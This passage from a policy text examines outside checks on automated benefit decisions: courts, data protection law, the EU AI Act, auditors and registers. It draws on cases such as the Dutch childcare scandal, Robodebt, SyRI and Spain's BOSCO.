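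Two weeks later, three ministers said they would start by reviewing a limited number of files, at the request of parents and young people. A review could lead to a child's return or to an acknowledgement of what happened. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) also reports that the cabinet plans to apologise to the children in January 2027, more than a year after it announced the apology. Statistics Netherlands could compare only averages, so someone has to read a family's file to judge whether the debt was decisive.

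### Robodebt's refunds

Australia took a simpler approach, in which nobody had to apply for recognition as a victim. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million for the roughly 470,000 Robodebt debts it had raised from averaged income. It began paying in July.

A class action then produced another A$112 million in a settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. The money was mostly compensation for the time people had been without their money. Nearly 400,000 people received an average of about A$280 each, with nothing extra for those who had lost a home.

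The royal commission on Robodebt considered a further compensation scheme in 2023 and advised against it, because people's circumstances varied too much for any set of criteria and the scheme would be very expensive to administer. The commission thought the money would do more good if the government raised benefits for everybody. The Dutch experience supports the warning about administration. But a general rise in benefits gives victims no more than other recipients, and gives nothing to victims who have since found work.

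The commission also uncovered evidence that officials had known more than they admitted, and the lawyers used it to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Divided among 400,000 people, that would average roughly A$1,190 each.

The Australian refunds were quick because the government repaid only the amounts recorded in its own database. The Dutch operation tried to repair people's lives, and it has taken far longer. The Dutch debts were also much larger, often tens of thousands of euros, so a refund with a little interest would have left many families much worse off than before the debts.

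A benefit agency could combine the two methods. When the Childcare Payments Agency finds that it wrongly stopped a €500 payment, its software could return the money the same day and add a fixed €100 for each month of delay, without the family having to fill in a form. For 490 families who each waited a month, the added compensation would cost €49,000.

Someone needs to review claims for larger losses individually, and the agency could accept part of the burden of proof for these claims. If a family lost its home within a year of the agency unlawfully stopping its benefits, the agency would pay up to, for example, €10,000 unless it could show another cause. It would sometimes pay for an eviction that would have happened anyway. Only families claiming more than €10,000 would have to prove their losses, and there should be few enough of them for an assessor to see each family within weeks.

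## Checking the system from outside: law, audits, courts and regulators

When an agency tests its own model and reviews its own decisions, those checks are not independent. The Dutch benefits office did not follow Sandra Palmen's advice to compensate the CAF 11 parents until outsiders had pressed it for more than two years. Courts, regulators and auditors can expose or forbid practices that an agency would rather leave alone, but most of them see only part of the system, and they usually act after the harm is done.

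### Decisions made by software alone

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects. The article covers any software, however simple, and does not mention AI.

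Article 22 of the GDPR rarely requires benefit agencies to stop automating decisions. It allows fully automated decisions if the person consents, if a contract makes them necessary, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Agencies normally rely on the last exception. The article sets minimum protections for decisions based on consent or a contract, including the right to reach a human being and to contest the decision, but the legislature chooses the protections when a law authorises the decision.

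The Netherlands permits automated decisions that an agency needs to make to fulfil a legal duty or public task, unless they involve profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. The permission covers the automated calculation of Dutch child benefit, but it would not cover a model that refused claims because of a predicted risk of fraud.

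An agency can also avoid Article 22 by putting an official between the software and the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

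SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, but the reasoning should apply at least as well within one agency. If caseworkers at the invented Childcare Payments Agency reject four flags out of five, they are not drawing strongly on the score. If they have five minutes per case and uphold most flags, a court might conclude that the flag is in effect the decision. The judgment sets no percentage. It is also unclear when being picked for a check affects a person enough for the rule to apply. A request for one invoice probably doesn't, but a suspended payment almost certainly does.

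### An explanation that fits the decision

An Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, how it had reached that result, and the information it gave her showed that she had very good credit.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company can't comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be short and clear enough to help anyone contest the result.

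The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much different data would have changed the outcome. A benefit agency might write, "We would not have picked your claim if your file had shown where you work," and a parent can respond to that. If a company says the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. That should help claimants whose agency bought its software from a private supplier.

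The right applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22, and the person has to ask for an explanation. Each explanation also covers only one case, so a migrant mother in Rotterdam would not have learned from hers how much more often the city's model flagged people like her.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must manage the risks, check the training data, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. A public body must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system.

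The Act applies only to software that infers how to produce its output, not to software that just carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's division and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would therefore have fallen outside it, although they did far more financial damage than most AI systems have. But the Act's scope extends beyond machine learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, includes expert systems (programs that reason from stored knowledge) in its list of AI technologies.

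| Kind of system | GDPR rule on automated decisions | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules refuse a benefit with no official involved | Applies | Do not apply |
| Fixed rules propose an amount and an official genuinely decides | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| A trained model refuses or cuts a benefit by itself | Applies | Apply |
| A trained model scores claims and an official decides | Applies if the official draws strongly on the score and the effect is significant | Apply if the model evaluates eligibility; open to argument if it only picks claims to check |
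| A language model corrects the spelling in a letter | Does not apply | Do not apply |

The rest of the GDPR, including its rules on accuracy and fairness, still applies to all five whenever they use personal data.

The AI Act also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A developer who claims this exemption must register the system, but since the 2026 amendments the register entry no longer includes a short public summary of the developer's reasons. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but benefit claimants and journalists will find it harder to challenge a dubious exemption.

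The high-risk duties for benefit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This creates an unfortunate incentive to launch early, since an agency that switches on a risk-scoring model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply, while one that waits until January 2028 must comply from the start.

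Organisations that use AI systems, not only those that develop them, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards. This change should help agencies find discrimination. Without such data, an agency can be unable to test its model for racial bias, as happened at Britain's benefits department.

### SyRI and the right to check

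In February 2020, before any of these AI rules, the district court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch state over SyRI, a system that pooled records from many public bodies to look for fraud. Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers had brought the case, which is the most famous court victory over a welfare algorithm.

The court accepted that the government had good reason to fight benefit fraud. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so outsiders could not check how SyRI chose people or whether it did so fairly. The judges held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households, and the court saw a risk that the system would make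 biased connections.

The court struck down the SyRI law because there was no way to check whether the system discriminated, without finding that it had. The claimants could win without showing that anyone had already been harmed, much as a safety engineer can act on a hazard before it causes an accident.

OpenGlobalRights calls the victory over SyRI hollow because the government was soon promoting a wider data-sharing bill, which critics named "Super-SyRI" and parliament passed in 2024. The criticism fairly describes Dutch politics, but the ruling did end SyRI. A bigger weakness of the courts is that they hear only the cases people bring. Parents in the childcare benefits scandal could hardly have sued over the risk-scoring model when the benefits office hadn't told them how it worked. When parents did go to court over the all-or-nothing rule, the judges sided with the office until 2019.

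### Spain's electricity discount

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. Government software called BOSCO checks who qualifies. The electricity company enters the customer's details, and BOSCO returns a yes or no, which the company has to follow. If the answer is no, neither the company nor the customer learns why.

The Spanish transparency organisation Civio asked for the program's documents and source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. In 2019 Civio revealed errors that had stopped eligible people from receiving help, as its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts. Civio later told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had demanded that large families give a form of consent the law did not require.

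Two lower courts still refused to release the code. They accepted the government's arguments that the code was protected intellectual property and that publishing it would help hackers reach sensitive records, such as whether an applicant had suffered domestic violence. Spain's Supreme Court overruled them on 11 September 2025 and answered both arguments in detail (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

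The judges agreed that the state owned the intellectual property in the code. But copyright mainly exists to reward creators and help them recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO to perform a public duty rather than to sell it. The government could also limit any damage by releasing the code under conditions, such as a ban on sharing it or a duty of confidentiality.

The government's experts had said that disclosing any program's code makes its security weaknesses more serious. The court found this argument too broad, because it would keep the code of every public program secret forever. It pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, and that outside readers can find weaknesses before an attacker does. BOSCO's code also contained no applicants' data.

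The judges gave particular weight to the fact that BOSCO gave no reasons for its refusals and, being automated, would repeat any error across many households. In their view, an official description of how the program was meant to work was not enough, because checking whether it followed the law required the code itself. They added that public access was more important because Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

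Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) states that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must now be transparent, which goes a little further than the judgment itself. The court wrote that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, and it weighed the interests for this program in particular. A court might decide differently about a risk-scoring model, because a fraudster could learn more from it than from a program that applies published income limits.

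BOSCO also shows how the GDPR and the AI Act differ. In 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classed BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system probably falls outside the AI Act because it translates fixed legal rules into code.

The seven-year fight over the code set a precedent, but at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, Civio still did not have the code and could not check it. Civio had found the errors early, through the specification and its own work. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing requests for other algorithms, including some in social security and public employment services.

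### Two fines and a watchdog

The Dutch data protection authority has fined the Tax Administration twice in connection with the scandal. One fine, of €2.75 million in December 2021, concerned the use of nationality data in the risk-scoring model and in searches for organised fraud. It also covered records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which the benefits office had kept without needing them.

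The second fine, €3.7 million in April 2022, concerned the FSV, a shared database of fraud suspicions that had included more than 270,000 people. The authority set a separate amount for each of six violations, including €1 million for having no legal basis, €750,000 for incorrect and outdated records, and €450,000 for consulting the internal privacy officer far too late. Both fines were based on general data protection rules rather than Article 22, so they did not depend on whether an official or a computer had made the final decision.

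The fines were a weak punishment. They totalled €6.45 million, about 0.13% of the €5 billion that the government, by 2022, expected to spend on compensation, and the money moved from one part of the state to another. They also came late, after the benefits office had dropped the citizenship indicator in 2018 and the Tax Administration had shut down the FSV in February 2020.

The investigations were more useful than the fines. The authority established how the risk-scoring model worked, which the first parliamentary inquiry was not allowed to examine. It was able to because it had the legal power to demand documents and question staff, and because data protection law requires officials to account for each field in a record.

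Since 2023 the authority has also housed the national algorithm watchdog. Segeren, who works at the authority, and colleagues describe the watchdog's job as analysing risks across whole sectors and coordinating the bodies that supervise them. It pays special attention to transparency, arbitrary treatment and discrimination. At the time of their study, the watchdog had no formal powers in its coordinating role, so it had to persuade other supervisors to use theirs.

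In the control structure, the watchdog receives feedback but has no control action of its own. It can warn that several agencies share a dangerous practice, and the authority it belongs to can step in if the practice breaks data protection law. But the all-or-nothing rule could ruin a parent whose data were accurate and lawfully held, and the watchdog could only publish a warning about such a rule. The AI Act will give supervisors stronger powers over AI systems, but those powers won't cover simple rules.

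### What the auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy, can start an audit without a complaint. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms. Auditors use it to check whether an organisation has set a clear purpose for its algorithm and made someone responsible for it, whether the model and data are sound and free of unwanted bias, whether the organisation respects privacy, and whether it controls who can access and change the system. Each of these checks includes ethical questions.

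The Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine government algorithms, ranging from simple to complex. It reported in 2022 that three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, did not check their crime prediction system for bias. Two organisations that had outsourced their algorithms had no proper agreement with their suppliers about who was responsible for what.

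The auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so the results don't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. An algorithm that failed also had not necessarily harmed anyone. It might have weak password controls and still pay every claimant correctly. Passing is no guarantee of fairness either, since a well-documented algorithm might apply a cruel rule. The audit is still the best evidence in the Netherlands that outside inspection finds weaknesses before they turn into scandals, because it covered systems that were already in use and had mostly attracted no public complaint.

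In 2024 the Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The auditors could report this to parliament but had no power to switch off any of the systems.

Auditors can also add to the pressure that produces harm. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its faulty fraud software after the state auditor had criticised the agency for missing overpayments. The auditor did not recommend the software, but an audit that counts only the money an agency failed to collect encourages managers to look for more debtors. Audits should also count the money that the agency wrongly withheld.

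### Registers and Canada's questionnaire

The Netherlands opened a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use in December 2022, but no law required agencies to list their algorithms in it. Only 5% of the AI systems in the 2024 survey appeared there. Entries can also be wrong, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check is.

Registers still have some value. Britain's published record of its model for Universal Credit advances disclosed that there was a random control sample, so outsiders knew what results to ask for. A register is most useful to journalists and researchers who already know what a good test looks like.

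Canada goes further and makes federal departments score their systems before using them. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software with fixed rules. The department answers a long questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the resulting score places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

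Suppose a system scores 56% of the maximum for risk. That puts it in level III, which starts just above 50%, so a person has to decide. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the scoring rules reduce the risk score by 15%, to 47.6%. That puts the system in level II, where the software may decide alone.

It is sensible to relax a requirement when a system has good safeguards, but the department fills in the questionnaire about its own project. Here, a few more favourable answers mean that a person no longer has to be involved in the decision. Level II still requires a review by an outside expert, who may challenge the department's answers.

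There is more evidence about whether departments complete the assessments than about whether the assessments improve decisions. In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden and colleagues published a list of about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while the official site held fewer than 20 assessments. This comparison overstates how many assessments departments failed to complete, because many of the tools made no decisions about people and the directive did not originally apply to older systems. But it shows how little of the government's automation the public could examine through the assessments. Researchers would have to compare error rates in similar systems with and without assessments to find out whether the assessments protect people.

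### Australia's unfinished framework

The two Robodebt recommendations that the Ombudsman applied to the aged-care tool were meant for automation across the whole government. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, covering explanations, review and published algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was for a body to audit both the technical workings of automated decisions and their fairness. The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023.

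In July 2026 a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies was still being planned. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead its development as one of five AI safety priorities, but the announcement created no new duties.

The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says that it would require openness about where agencies use automation, human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. According to a machine-written summary on the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) page of OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, the bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, create a public register and let the Commonwealth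 Ombudsman audit systems. The audit power would largely carry out recommendation 17.2.

The bill seems unlikely to pass. Bills from members outside the government seldom do, and this one got no further than the start of its second reading, on the day Chaney introduced it. OPAX lists five earlier bills from Chaney, four of which dropped off the House's agenda without a result. The bill may still influence the government's framework by giving ministers a drafted text to accept or argue with.

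A more modest change will take effect on 10 December 2026, under amendments that parliament made to the Privacy Act in 2024. Organisations covered by the Act, including most federal agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. They must also list the kinds of information and decisions involved. The rules apply to decisions to grant or refuse a benefit and include simple software, so they would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

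These duties should at least improve on current practice. According to iTnews, the Australian information regulator published research in January 2026 on the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none published a policy on how they did it. Some of the 23 may not have used their authority, but readers could not tell which ones from the websites.

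A privacy policy would have done little for most people with a Robodebt notice, because it describes kinds of decisions in general and doesn't explain any one person's debt. The new duties also don't create a right to human review or an auditor. But if the policy had clearly stated that the agency used annual income data to calculate fortnightly debts, a lawyer or journalist who read it might have spotted the fault much sooner.

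### Cost, gaming and paperwork

Outside checks cost money and delay useful systems, but these drawbacks are small when a system can cut off a family's income. Officials who object to the checks on these grounds have a reasonable case for a program that sorts incoming mail. The EU gave the same grounds as a reason for its 2026 amendments, saying that the burden of compliance was heavier than expected.

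Suppose an outside auditor picks 200 of the Childcare Payments Agency's stopped payments at random every year and spends three hours on each. At €100 an hour, this costs €60,000, or 60 cents per household. Under the agency's original plan, software would have taken €245,000 a month from 490 innocent families. Catching the problem one month sooner would save those families about four times the cost of the audit. But if the agency funded the audit, it would bear the cost while the families got the benefit, so parliament or a ministry should pay instead.

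Fraud investigators worry that openness will teach people to cheat. The danger depends on what the system does. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that anyone can read in the official gazette, so its code should give fraudsters little help. Disclosing the factors in a risk-scoring model can be riskier, because fraudsters who learn that a long distance between home and childcare centre raises the score can invent a centre nearby. But disclosure can also improve compliance, since most parents who learn that a missing signature raises the score will sign the form.

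An agency can therefore publish its model's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its error rates for different groups, and show the exact weights only to auditors and courts. Its random checks can help show whether the weights have leaked. In a random sample with 20 fraudulent households, the invented agency's model should flag about 12. If it flags only six of 20 the next year, fraudsters may have learned to avoid detection, though chance or a change in the caseload could also explain the drop.

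The hardest objection to answer is that agencies will satisfy every outside check on paper and carry on as before. Much of the evidence supports it. Spain's government still had not handed over the code months after losing in the country's highest court, and in its register, Amsterdam praises a model that failed its trial. Stricter forms won't solve this, because agencies can complete them without changing what they do.

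Outside checks work better when the checker examines real cases. The Dutch Council of State learned more about the benefits office's records by asking staff to demonstrate a search than it could have from a written assurance. In the Austrian credit case, an inspector who read only Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK would have concluded that the company had met its legal duty and that CK had excellent credit. The inspector would have had to compare the explanation with the refusal of CK's phone contract to see that the two contradicted each other.
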